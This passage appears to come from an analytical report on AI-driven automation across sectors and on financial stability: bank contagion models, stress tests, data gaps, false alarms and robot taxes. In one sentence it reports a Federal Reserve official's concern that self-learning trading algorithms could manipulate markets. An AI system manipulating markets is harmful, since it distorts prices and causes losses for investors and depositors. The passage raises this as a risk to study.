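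If banks sell only when they reach a limit, shocks to several sectors at once can cause larger losses than the same shocks would cause separately. Take a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 10 that must keep capital of at least 8% of its assets. If it loses 2 on either law firms or software companies, it has capital of 8 and assets of 98, just over 8%, so it sells nothing. If it loses 2 on both, its capital falls to 6, which supports assets of only 75, so it has to sell 21 of its remaining 96. If every unit sold lowers the price by 0.1%, the price falls by 2.1%, and another bank holding 50 of the same asset loses about 1. That second bank would have lost nothing if only one sector had failed.

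A recent episode unrelated to automation shows the mechanism. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributes part of a rise in French government bond yields to hedge funds cutting their borrowing. Many such funds were following similar strategies in several countries, but the effect on other bond markets was limited.

### What share prices can reveal

CoVaR and SRISK do without a map of loans or holdings. They use the share prices of financial firms.

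CoVaR builds on value at risk, the loss that an investor should expect to exceed only rarely, say one week in twenty. In *CoVaR* (2016), Adrian and Brunnermeier calculate the value at risk of the whole financial system in weeks when one particular bank is in distress, and compare it with the system's value at risk when that bank is having an ordinary week:

$$\Delta\text{CoVaR}_i = \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ in distress}) - \text{VaR}(\text{system} \mid i \text{ normal}).$$

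If the system's one-in-twenty loss is 3% when the bank has an ordinary week and 8% when it has a bad one, ΔCoVaR is 5 percentage points. The measure can't distinguish contagion, where the bank's trouble causes losses in the system, from common exposure, where the same bad news hits both.

SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define it as

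$$\text{SRISK} = kD - (1-k)\,W\,(1 - L),$$

where D is the firm's debt, W is the market value of its shares, k is the capital ratio it needs, and L is the fraction of its share value that it would lose in the crisis. A firm with debts of 92 and shares worth 10 has more than enough capital if k is 8%. If the crisis halves its share price, it is short by 0.08 × 92 − 0.92 × 10 × 0.5, or about 2.8.

| Method | How losses travel | Data needed | Can it assess a shock that has never occurred? |
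|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Unpaid debts | Debts between banks and each bank's other assets | Yes, if the analyst supplies the loan losses |
| DebtRank | Falling value of loans to weakened banks | Loans between banks and each bank's capital | Yes, on the same condition |
| Fire sales | Falling prices of assets held in common | Each institution's holdings and the effect of sales on prices | Partly, since the price effects come from past sales |
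| CoVaR | Not modelled | Share prices | Only if firms' shares move together as they did before |
| SRISK | Not modelled | Share prices and debts | The analyst can choose a larger market fall, but not its cause |

One advantage of share prices is that they reflect what investors expect, so the shares of lenders to law firms and software companies might fall together long before any borrower defaults. CoVaR would detect that joint fall. But a supervisor could not use it to estimate what happens if AI disrupts ten sectors, because no past week resembles that.

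Clearing models and DebtRank can handle such a shock only when given the initial losses, the 7 and the 14 in the example. Estimating those losses is the hard part, and it requires a model of how automation affects borrowers. If the losses from two sectors interact, for instance because their displaced workers compete for the same vacancies, the financial model starts from a joint loss larger than 14.

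### Household debt

A couple may be able to pay their mortgage on either salary alone, but not if they lose both. If one works at a law firm and the other at a bank, they keep their home if AI displaces workers in only one of those sectors, but may lose it if both automate. A lender that records only combined income could not distinguish this couple from one whose salaries come from unrelated, less exposed sectors.

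There is little sign so far of such defaults, or of the job losses that would cause them. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in September 2026 that AI had not yet materially affected the labour market, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Barr: 'now is the time' to prepare for AI-driven job losses*.

The lack of a measured effect of generative AI on employment does not rule out job losses. American workers spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) finds that, in its two main comparisons, employment data cannot exclude the possibility that employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs. In one comparison, the data allow an employment response of up to 0.39 for each unit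 of working time spent with AI, and turning all the savings into job losses would require a response of 0.36. These bounds rest on strong assumptions, including that AI use is proportional to a measure of how exposed each occupation is. Even full conversion would be a small shock at current levels of use, so it would be little guide to how households would cope with a large one.

The Bank of England report finds households resilient overall, but higher interest rates and costs are also shrinking some households' financial buffers by using up their spare income.

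### Loans to firms that AI makes obsolete

Banks have mostly treated AI as good news for their borrowers. Buchetti, Eufinger and colleagues (2026), in *Headwind or tailwind?*, studied the one-year default probabilities that banks in Germany, France, Italy and Spain estimated and reported for unlisted companies between 2021 and 2024. As public attention to AI increased after the release of ChatGPT, banks lowered these estimates by about 5% (for example, from 2% to 1.9%) for borrowers in the industries most exposed to AI, relative to other borrowers. The reduction was about 7% for firms that use relatively little labour and about 3% for labour-intensive ones.

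The improvement was uneven within industries. Banks used to regard the largest firm in a market as much safer than its smallest competitor, and AI narrowed that gap. The leader's assessed default risk rose by about 8% relative to the smallest firm's in the same highly exposed market. Leaders also had 3.8% less drawn credit by the same comparison, and their usual advantage in paying on time shrank. If AI helps small rivals undercut leaders in every sector, a bank that lends to market leaders in twenty industries is less diversified than it looks, because its borrowers share the same weakness whatever their industry.

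Banks with specialist knowledge of an industry were more optimistic than other banks lending to the same firm, reducing their default estimates by a further 11–16%. Buchetti and colleagues couldn't determine which banks were right, and they caution that the study measures banks' opinions, not whether AI has made borrowers safer. Many banks use their own default estimates to calculate how much capital they need, so optimism about AI reduces the capital they must hold against loans to the industries that AI could change most.

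The study covers bank loans, and its data end in 2024. The Bank for International Settlements noted that US investment funds have also lent heavily to software companies, but it found no AI-related damage to those loans.

### Debt that pays for AI

Technology companies are borrowing so quickly to build data centres that they have begun to affect the whole bond market. The Bank of England estimated that large technology firms would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is around 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

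Some AI investment returns to the investor as revenue. For example, a chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such arrangements make it hard to gauge genuine demand for AI. The Bank of England's report adds that AI financing is deepening links across the global financial system, so trouble is more likely to spread.

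Loans to AI companies and loans to the companies AI threatens go bad in opposite circumstances, which gives some protection to lenders that hold both. Suppose a bank with capital of 10 lends to software companies and data centres. It loses 7 on software companies that customers no longer need if AI succeeds, or 7 on data centres with too few customers if AI disappoints. Its capital covers either loss, and the two outcomes can't both happen.

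Bank A's loans to data centres offset its losses on software companies only if AI companies earn the money that other firms lose, and much of that money might go to customers instead, through lower prices. AI could replace the software companies while competition between AI developers pushes prices so low that the data centres can't repay their loans. Bank A would then lose 14 and cause Bank B to fail.

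### Falling share prices

In a speech reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026), Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh described how, after years of investment and rising share prices, expected returns could fall, shares could drop, and a slowdown with higher unemployment could follow. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), 87% of the market contacts surveyed for the Federal Reserve's November stability report named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. This figure measures concern rather than exposure, and the respondents' worries included cyberattacks and complex financing as well as a fall in share prices.

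The ECB concludes in its review that a fall in AI-related assets would not hit euro-area banks hard directly, but it might hit the investment funds and other non-banks to which they are closely linked. The fire-sale calculation applies to the funds, since many of them own the same shares. In Britain, repeated changes in expectations of AI companies' future earnings had already added to market volatility by November, but the Bank of England found that the financial system had coped.

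Share prices might fall because automation is progressing more slowly than investors hoped. Losses from such a fall are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if automation went faster.

### AI systems that trade alike

Barr warned in a November speech that many traders using a few AI models trained on overlapping data might react to news in the same way (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). If they all sold at once, prices would fall further than the news justified. Reuters reports that Barr also raised the possibility of self-learning trading algorithms manipulating markets.

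Customers' AI agents could similarly strain banks by moving deposits to whichever account pays best. Barr thinks they might act faster than banks can respond. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make runs caused by agents unlikely any time soon. That inertia is another buffer, but agents could remove it if enough people used them.

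Evidence that banks' AI systems already behave alike is thin. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, studied 809 US financial institutions and argues that AI is making them "algorithmically coupled". The main evidence is that a bank earns more when similar banks adopt generative AI. If all its peers adopted it, the bank's return on equity would be about 0.7 percentage points higher, before any further feedback. But Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if it mentions generative AI in its official filings, and treats two banks as linked if they are about the same size. The study has no data on loans between banks or on which models they use, and a shared rise in profits doesn't show that the banks would also fail together.

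Kikuchi also estimates that adopting generative AI initially lowered banks' return on equity by 4.3 percentage points, and by more at smaller banks. If so, adoption would slow the rebuilding of capital just when banks might need it. But the estimate is large, and it may partly reflect other events in the same period, including steep rises in interest rates and the failure of several regional banks in 2023.

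If banks' systems share a weakness, supervisors may not be able to watch for it and step in. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't remove the risk that comes from a shared model, and that authorities would have to limit dependence on any one model beforehand.

### What central banks have tested

A stress test estimates how a severe but plausible scenario would affect firms, banks or the whole economy. Central banks were running or preparing several AI-related exercises by the end of 2026. None of the published descriptions includes a scenario in which several sectors automate at once, workers and firms lose income, and the losses reach lenders.

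The Bank of England has come closest to testing the whole financial system together. Its current system-wide exploratory scenario covers banks, insurers and asset managers at the same time and focuses on private markets, where funds buy companies or lend to them directly. According to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), the scenario is a deep recession after a global supply and geopolitical shock, including a fall in the value of AI companies and a setback to AI's development.

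The scenario assumes less automation than investors expected, so it can test the debts that pay for AI and the effects of falling share prices, but not the effects of AI replacing workers and borrowers faster than expected. AI is one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise, but the Bank had not decided as of October.

Business Quarter reports in *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) that the Bank also plans to add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 test of operational resilience. That test concerns cyberattacks and interruptions to services. A related exercise will examine how authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous cyber incidents, but it does not address automation. Researchers have also concentrated on cyber threats. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026) gives supervisors six scenarios in which an attack on an AI supplier spreads through banks, each simulated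 20 times.

The Bank of England judges in its November stability report that AI financing, higher interest rates and strained government finances together make it more likely that several weaknesses will cause trouble at the same time. The report's summary does not estimate how much more damage they would do together than separately.

Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026), a special feature the ECB published in November, covers both banks' own use of AI and the companies they lend to. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) describes an indicator of which companies face opportunities and risks from AI. A sizeable share do, mostly in information technology and finance. The feature also warns that financial firms using AI for different purposes may still depend on the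 same few providers, and calls for better data. EconoTimes' account mentions surveys and existing research but no simulation of automation across sectors. Such an indicator could supply one of the missing inputs for that kind of simulation by identifying which of a bank's borrowers are exposed.

In the United States, Warsh said in November that Federal Reserve staff had begun to evaluate scenarios for AI's effects. The scenarios range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure (Pringle, 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). Warsh also mentioned widespread job losses as a risk in his speech, so the scenarios might eventually cover job displacement in many sectors.

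In March 2026 Chen posted an academic paper that attempted something like this, a "macro-financial stress test of rapid AI adoption". In November, Meng and Chen replaced it with their study of what employment data can rule out, which contains no stress test. The March results therefore shouldn't count as evidence about how AI would affect banks.

Ordinary stress tests might offer some protection. Regulators regularly test whether banks could survive a deep recession, and a bank with enough capital to do so also has a buffer against losses from automation. The protection is only partial because the losses could fall on different borrowers. Recessions usually hurt builders and shops, and lenders have decades of experience with those losses. Automation might hurt borrowers that lenders have long regarded as safe, such as lawyers with large mortgages and software companies with steady subscription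 income.

A supervisor could use existing methods to test for the interaction by running the same model with law automated, with software automated, and with both. Counting bank failures as well as losses in each run would catch a case like Bank A's. The system-wide exercises have so far used a single combined scenario, which can show that the financial system survives a joint shock but not how much of the damage comes from the shocks happening together.

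## Whether the models can be measured and tested well enough to give a warning

A supervisor would need six kinds of data to model all the links between sectors and run the model with law automated, with software automated, and with both: input-output tables, the links between individual firms, AI use in each sector, elasticities of substitution, the rates at which displaced workers find jobs, and the balance sheets of lenders and households. All six exist in some form, but much of the data dates from before firms used much AI.

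### What data exist

Input-output tables often appear three years or more after the year they describe. *Persistence and Change in National Production Networks* (Liu and Lin, 2026) tested how fast they go out of date in 25 economies that had a national table for every year from 2000 to 2020. It rescaled each table so that every industry had the same total sales and total purchases, which leaves only the pattern of which industries buy from which. A one-year-old table puts 6.6% of that pattern in the wrong place, a five-year-old table 14.7% and a ten-year-old table 21.2%. Tables from the five most similar economies misplace 24% to 25% whatever their age, so a country's own old table is usually a better guide than tables from similar economies.

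National production networks have changed slowly. The error from using an old input-output table grows roughly with the square root of the table's age, as it would if each year's changes had no consistent direction. AI could make the error grow faster if it leads industries to shift their purchases towards software and computing year after year. The changes would then accumulate, and the error after nine years could be closer to nine times the one-year error than to three times. Liu and Lin's test ends in 2020, before the release of ChatGPT.

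Recent tables can also be estimates. The OECD lists national tables for 52 of its 80 economies in 2019, but only 20 in 2022. Liu and Lin found that 67 of the 80 tables for 2022 closely resemble one average pattern, probably because the compilers used other countries' structures to fill the gaps. In the OECD's US table, the construction industry's purchases from itself jump from under 0.1% of its domestic inputs in 2021 to 15% in 2022, while Eurostat's 2022 figure is 0.03%. An analyst looking for early effects of AI could mistake the OECD's jump for a reorganisation of American industry.

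Links between firms are harder to observe. Hungary and Ecuador can map almost their whole economies from value-added tax records, but the United States has no such tax. Some researchers use other data instead. *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models* (2026) maps the semiconductor industry from archived web pages, but leaves out 2015 and 2016 because the archive was too incomplete. *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction* (2026) uses sector tables to help infer links between firms, but cautions that the tables and the links do not correspond one to one.

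Data on supply links between firms also goes out of date much faster than data on trade between sectors. Reisch, Borsos and Thurner (2025), in *Supply chain network rewiring dynamics at the firm-level*, found that 55% of the supply links in Hungary in one year had gone by the next. The links with the largest payments lasted much longer, with about a 99% chance of surviving each month. Sector tables can stay accurate despite this turnover because a firm can change suppliers and still buy from the same sector, as a restaurant does when it changes butchers.

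Figures on AI use are recent, but they differ widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI.

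Part of the gap comes from the size of the firms surveyed. The share was 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees in the Census Bureau's October figures, which Willison (2026) charts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The wording of the question also matters. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, so figures from before and after the change are not comparable (Federal Reserve, 2026).

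None of these figures measures the size of an automation shock, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with AI or AI reviews every contract. Baslandze and colleagues come closer by asking executives how AI had changed their revenue and employment. The answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The same executives reported larger gains when asked directly about productivity.

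Elasticities of substitution are even more uncertain. Economists infer them from how buyers responded to past price changes, and AI may alter that response. Dueñas and Mandel cite research linking heavier use of digital equipment and software to changes in these elasticities, but that research gives no single value for modellers to use for digital inputs. The uncertainty matters because the elasticity can determine whether an interaction is positive or negative, as it did for law and banking when workers could move freely.

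The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures re-employment by surveying displaced workers every two years. In recent rounds, about two thirds of those who had held their old job for at least three years had found another. That rate depends on how many other people were looking for work. In the example with ten vacancies, the re-employment rate fell from 100% to 63% when both law and banking automated. A model that treats a historical re-employment rate as constant leaves out this interaction between sectors, which it was built to find.

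Balance sheets are the most up to date of the six. Banks report their assets and capital to supervisors every quarter, but supervisors usually keep data on loans between banks confidential. Private credit funds disclose less, and the Federal Reserve surveys household wealth and debt only every three years. Even a complete set of balance sheets would not show which borrowers AI is likely to harm.

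### What sector averages leave out

Suppose the legal sector consists of two equal firms, one working only for banks and the other only for hospitals. A sector table records that the legal sector sells half its output to banks and half to hospitals. If the firm serving banks closes, a model based on the table divides the loss between banks and hospitals, even though the banks bear all of it.

*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* shows that real sectors are often this mixed. On average, the purchases of two Hungarian firms in the same industry overlap by 23.5%. The researchers simulated 1,000 versions of an early-pandemic shock that hit different firms but were the same size in each industry. The sector model gave a loss of 9.6% of national output every time, while the firm-level model gave losses from 10.5% to 15.3%. In insurance,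 the largest loss was 41 times the smallest. When the firm-level model let firms freely replace one input with another, the range for the whole economy narrowed to between 9.5% and 10.8%, so the sector model's error comes largely from inputs that firms can't do without.

Averages also hide dangerous combinations of firms. Fialkowski and colleagues simulated the joint failure of two million random pairs of firms in Ecuador. For most pairs, the joint loss was close to the sum of the separate losses, and only 0.14% had a joint loss more than four times the sum. On average, interactions raised the loss from a pair's failure by 0.71%. But in a targeted search, they found one pair whose separate losses added up to 0.36% of the network's output and whose joint failure would eliminate 94% of it.

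Firm size is a poor guide to which pairs of firms would do the most damage if they failed together. In Ecuador's shellfish supply chain, the largest cargo handler has 33% of its market and the fifth-largest has 5%. If both fail, the chain loses 35% of its output, five times the sum of the losses from each failing alone. If the two largest fail, the chain loses only 6.7%, slightly less than the sum of their separate losses. All these firms belong to the same sector, so a sector-level table could not distinguish the two cases.

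Like the Hungarian risk scores, these simulated losses are closer to worst cases than to forecasts. Some of the dangerous combinations seem to last, since three of the strongly amplified pairs in the 2015 data also appear in the 2010 data. A sector model can be nearly right about the average pair and still give no warning of a strongly amplified one.

### Networks that change with technology

Even a perfect map of today's links may not describe an economy that uses AI widely. Suppose a bank's own staff can process a loan for 100, or do part of the work for 40 while the bank buys legal review from a law firm and credit checks from a software company. Each service costs 40 at first, so the second method costs 120 and the bank doesn't use it.

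Suppose a bank can process loans with its own staff for 100, or for 120 by buying in legal review and credit checks at 40 each. If AI cuts the price of only one of these services to 25, buying in costs 105 and the bank still uses its own staff. If both prices fall to 25, buying in costs 90, so the bank switches and saves 10. The whole saving is an interaction effect, because neither price cut alone would make the bank switch. A model based on last year's input-output table would not predict this saving, because the bank bought neither service last year. The switch also creates a new weakness, since the bank can no longer process loans if either supplier fails.

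*Endogenous Production Networks* (Acemoglu and Azar, 2020) gives a general theory of how producers choose their inputs. Each product can be made from labour and any of several combinations of other products, each with its own productivity, and producers choose the cheapest combination at current prices. With 20 products, each producer can choose among 2¹⁹ combinations of the other 19, or about 524,000, and one more product doubles that number. A better technology in one industry lowers that industry's price, which can lead its customers to adopt new inputs and lower their own prices, changing what their customers choose. Under reasonable restrictions on the available technologies, improvements make the network denser. Jackson and Kanik similarly conclude that automation makes the network denser, and that the producers of automation and their suppliers become more central to it.

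How much changes in the links between firms matter for a forecast depends on what the model is for. *Endogenous Production Networks with Fixed Costs* fits a model with changing links to Belgian firms and simulates trade shocks. Many firms change suppliers in the simulations, but the effect on welfare differs only moderately from that in a model with fixed links. This result supports using an existing input-output table to estimate average gains and losses over a few years. But trade shocks mostly change the prices of inputs that firms already know how to use, whereas AI adds new inputs.

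Changing supply links can also make an economy safer. In the model of *Resilient-to-Fragile Transition and Excess Volatility in Supply Chain Networks* (2026), the threshold at which production collapses disappears if firms have enough alternative suppliers for critical inputs. But the firms have to switch before the crisis develops, so they may need to arrange the alternatives in advance. A model that assumes a fixed network would overstate the danger for firms that had done so.

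### What employment data can rule out

Researchers can test a model of displacement by comparing its predictions with actual changes in employment. But Meng and Chen found that US data don't rule out the possibility that employers have turned all of the time that AI saves into fewer jobs.

If workers in an occupation spend 10% of their time using AI, they save about 3.6% of their hours, at the rate US workers report. Employment would fall by about 3.6% if employers turned the whole saving into job cuts. Meng and Chen's data can't rule out a fall that large, because their upper bound of 0.39 allows one of up to about 3.9%, but the data are also consistent with no job losses. Their second comparison is even less informative, because it allows a fall of about 4.5%.

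The main difficulty is that AI has taken up only about 5% of working hours, so job losses would be hard to detect even if all of those hours turned into lost jobs. A separate estimate covering 686 occupations would have to be two to three times as precise to rule out losses on that scale. Heavier use of AI would make job losses easier to detect, but more of them might have happened by then.

Meng and Chen's calculation also assumes that AI's effect on exposed occupations doesn't spill over to the others. If displaced paralegals take jobs in less exposed occupations, employment there rises and the comparison overstates the damage. If they stop eating out and waiters lose their jobs, employment falls in both groups and the comparison understates the damage. Such studies are therefore poorly suited to testing models of the links between sectors.

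*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), published by the ECB in June, appears to show a much larger effect. Moder and Pommer estimate that between 2019 and 2025 employment in occupations at high risk of replacement by AI grew about 15 percentage points less than in occupations at low risk. The comparison allows for differences between industries, and the gap widened faster after the release of ChatGPT. But the comparison starts three years before that release, spans the pandemic and doesn't account for which employers adopted AI. Moder and Pommer describe the effect on total employment as inconclusive and find no significant effect on wages.

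The evidence is stronger for young workers, but economists still dispute the cause. Meng and Chen report that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 19% employment gap for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and that Tucker found a 12.4% decline for those aged 22 to 24. The 19% gap shrinks after adjusting for education and partly predates generative AI. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the 12.4% decline to monetary policy. Young workers in exposed occupations also had similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009.

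AI could sharply reduce employment among young workers without visibly changing total employment. If people in their early twenties make up 5% of an occupation, a 19% fall in their employment reduces the total by about 1%, well within the range that Meng and Chen cannot rule out. The fall could still be an early sign of a wider problem if employers adjust by hiring fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years, though on average they expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three.

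### False alarms

Even a good model can give warnings that are wrong most of the time. Suppose a model gives a warning in 80% of crisis years and 10% of calm years, and a crisis occurs in 5% of years. Over 1,000 years, it would give 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so about 70% of its warnings would be wrong.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis years | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Calm years | 95 | 855 | 950 |

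Only 40 of the 135 alarms are right, or about 30%. The signal is still informative, since the chance of a crisis is 30% after an alarm and about 1% without one. But alarms are less reliable when crises are rarer. If a crisis occurred in only 1% of years, about 7% of the same signal's alarms would be right.

Waiting for two signals to agree would make alarms more reliable if the signals' errors were independent. With two signals of this quality, 77% of joint alarms would then be right, but they would catch only 64% of crises. Two models built on the same input-output table and the same estimates of AI exposure would tend to be wrong together, so their agreement would be weaker evidence of a crisis.

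Indicators of financial crises have had mixed success. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) found that after three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, a country has about a 40% chance of entering a crisis within the next three years, compared with about 7% in normal times. That is a useful warning, but most such booms are not followed by a crisis within that period. In *Cross-country causes and consequences of the 2008 crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2012) tested more than sixty possible causes in 107 countries. They could not link most of the commonly cited causes to how badly each country suffered, even though they already knew when the crisis had happened.

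These indicators could draw on dozens of past crises, but AI automating many sectors at once has never caused a crisis. Nobody can therefore calculate how often such crises occur or what share of them a signal would detect.

An input-output table by itself gives little warning of a slump. *Input-Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics for Short-Run GDP Forecasting* (Jaraiz and Pinacho, 2026) gives the year-by-year results behind Jaraiz's average errors for Austria. The growth forecasts stayed between 2.0% and 3.2% from 2011 to 2019. Actual growth fell to zero in 2013, when the model had forecast 2.7%. In each of the four years affected by the euro-area debt crisis, the forecast was 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points too high. Jaraiz and Pinacho attribute these errors partly to events that input-output tables don't contain.

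### Ranking without forecasting

Defenders of economic models can argue that a model may be able to identify the sectors whose joint automation would do most damage, find the limit that would bind first, or compare two scenarios, even if it can't predict when anything will happen. Similarly, an engineer can work out which beam of a bridge would break first without knowing when an overloaded lorry will cross it. In the law and banking example, the shortage of vacancies is visible without a forecast of when either sector will automate.

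Comparing scenarios works best when the model makes the same error in each. If it overstates every effect by a fifth, it also overstates the interaction by a fifth but still gets the sign right. Independent errors are more damaging because the interaction combines three estimates. Suppose a model puts the gains from automating law, banking and both at 10, 20 and 36, each with a typical error of 2. The interaction is 36 − 10 − 20 = 6, with a typical error of about 3.5. An interaction can be too uncertain to rank even when the separate effects are fairly well known.

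Rankings also depend on the data. Liu and Lin ranked industries by their output multiplier, the total domestic output needed to supply one unit of final demand, using tables from both the OECD and Eurostat. In economies with good data, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.82. Across all the economies in both databases, it fell to 0.72 in 2022, when many OECD tables were estimates. Small differences in rank, such as third versus sixth, therefore mean little, but the difference between top and bottom is probably real. A ranking of interactions would be less stable because it also depends on elasticities and vacancies.

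An analyst could test a ranking by recalculating it with another database, an older table and other plausible elasticities. If the most dangerous pairs change each time, the ranking is arbitrary. A stable ranking can still be uninformative, so it should also predict damage better than a simple list based on each sector's sales and exposure to AI. To check whether the links improve the prediction, the analyst could shuffle them at random while keeping each sector's size, and see whether the shuffled network predicts just as well.

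The strongest test of a model is to publish its ranking of sector pairs before the events it is meant to predict. Suppose a model marks 19 of the 190 pairs among twenty sectors as dangerous, and ten pairs later suffer joint losses well above the sum of their separate ones. A random list of 19 would include one of the ten on average, and five or more about once in a thousand tries. Five correct pairs would be good evidence for the model, though weaker than those odds suggest, because many pairs share a sector and tend to have losses at the same time.

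The analyst would also need to estimate what each sector would have lost if it alone had been disrupted in order to score the ranking. AI outages offer the best opportunity to test it, since some disrupt a single provider and others several at once, and firms can measure lost output within days. A ranking that passed this test would still be unproven for job losses, which depend on vacancies and household spending and could take years to appear.

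## Whether the models could guide the pace of deployment

Suppose a model's ranking of sector pairs passed every test, and law and banking came out on top. A government would then know where to expect trouble, but not whether to slow anything down. Pacing means deliberately setting how fast, or in what order, sectors adopt AI. The argument for it needs six premises:

1. Automating certain sectors together has a harmful interaction.
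2. Slower or staggered adoption makes that interaction smaller.
3. Firms won't slow down enough by themselves.
4. A regulator can see the problem in time to act.
5. The harm avoided is worth more than the output lost by waiting.
6. No cheaper remedy would do the same job.

Economists have developed several theories in which slowing automation makes people better off. Few of them involve an interaction between sectors.

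### Buffers that refill

Most harmful interactions in the models arise when two sectors draw on a buffer that is big enough for only one, such as vacancies, a bank's capital or a central bank's room to cut interest rates. Delaying automation in one sector helps only if the buffer refills in the meantime. In the earlier example, law and banking together needed six more vacancies than there were. If two open each year, automation in banking would have to wait three years.

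A buffer can also shrink while a sector waits to automate. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the central bank can run out of room to cut interest rates some years into the transition. If banking automated several years after law, its layoffs might therefore come when the central bank could no longer respond by cutting rates.

### A tax while workers change jobs

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, explain why a government might slow down automation that eventually makes everyone better off. In their model, workers start out alike but do different jobs. Machines arrive that can do some of those jobs, and they become cheaper over time. Nobody will pay a worker more than a machine costs for the same work, so the wage in an automated job x, relative to its level before automation, is

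$$w_x = \frac{1+\tau_x}{A_x},$$

where A is the machine's productivity and τ is the tax on it. If a machine can do the work for 80% of the old wage, pay falls to 80%. A 10% tax on the machine raises pay to 88%. Each year some workers leave for jobs that machines can't do, so the tax helps fewer people and eventually falls to zero.

The best tax at any moment depends on how much an extra dollar would help the people still in automated jobs:

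$$\tau = \sum_x \frac{\text{wages in } x}{\text{spending on machines}} \times \left(\frac{\chi_x}{\bar{\chi}} - 1\right) \times \left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_x}{\partial \ln k}\right).$$

Here χₓ is the value to society of an extra dollar for workers in job x, χ̄ is the average across all workers, and the last term is the percentage by which 1% more machines lowers pay in job x. Suppose paralegals earn twice what firms spend on the machines, an extra dollar for them is worth 20% more to society than one for the average worker, and 1% more machines lowers their pay by 0.1%. Paralegals then add 2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points, to the tax.

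Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to the automation of routine clerical, sales, production and transport jobs in the United States. People who held such jobs in 1985 had 16% slower income growth by 2007 than comparable workers. The model matches that figure if only 2.7% of affected workers change occupation each year. Another 2% retire each year, and their successors start in other jobs. At the combined rate, half the affected workers are still in the same jobs after about 15 years.

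The best initial tax is 7.5–10% in the paper's introduction and 7–16% in its detailed results, depending on how well households can borrow and share risks. In the most cautious case, the tax falls from 7% to 2.5% by 2010. Without a tax, automation lowers the lifetime welfare of affected workers by 1–3% and raises everyone else's by 8%. The tax raises affected workers' welfare by two to four percentage points and lowers everyone else's by one or two.

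If machines had improved at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax in place. Slower technical progress makes every machine less productive and raises no revenue, whereas a small tax raises revenue and mainly discourages firms from buying machines that barely save money. A limit on the number of machines would fall somewhere between the two. It could protect wages as effectively as a tax, but the firms permitted to automate would keep the money that the tax would have collected.

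When workers can save, the best policy in the model holds automation back almost completely for the first four or five years, which gives people time to save and change jobs. Lehr and Restrepo point out that a government could do the same by announcing the technology in advance and committing to deploy it gradually later.

The case for going slowly depends on how fast workers change industries. Colombia cut its import tariffs sharply between 1990 and 1992, and Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3% of affected workers changed industry each year. At that rate, the best policy would have kept a quarter of the original tariff after ten years. Colombia's rapid reform would have been right if about 20% of workers had changed industry each year.

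The model covers several occupations, and automating one changes pay in the others. But it assumes workers leave automated jobs at the same rate no matter how many others are leaving, so it leaves out the competition for vacancies that made automating law and banking together worse than automating each alone. If that competition halved the rate at which people change occupation, it would take 21 years instead of 15 for half the workers to leave the affected jobs, and the tax would need to last longer. A model of labour mobility could estimate how much competition slows these moves.

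### Robot taxes and inequality

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, reach a similar timetable in a different way. In their model, people choose their skills, but today's routine workers can no longer switch to non-routine jobs. The best policy is to tax robots until those workers have retired.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, derive tax formulas from evidence on who gains and loses from a technology. The resulting tax is small, between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?* Costinot and Werning focus on lasting inequality between people who differ from the start, whereas Lehr and Restrepo focus on temporary hardship among people who were once alike.

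Costinot and Werning also find that the best tax may fall as automation deepens, even if inequality is rising. One possible reason comes from Lehr and Restrepo's formula, which divides by spending on machines, so the same percentage effect on wages justifies a smaller tax when machines are common.

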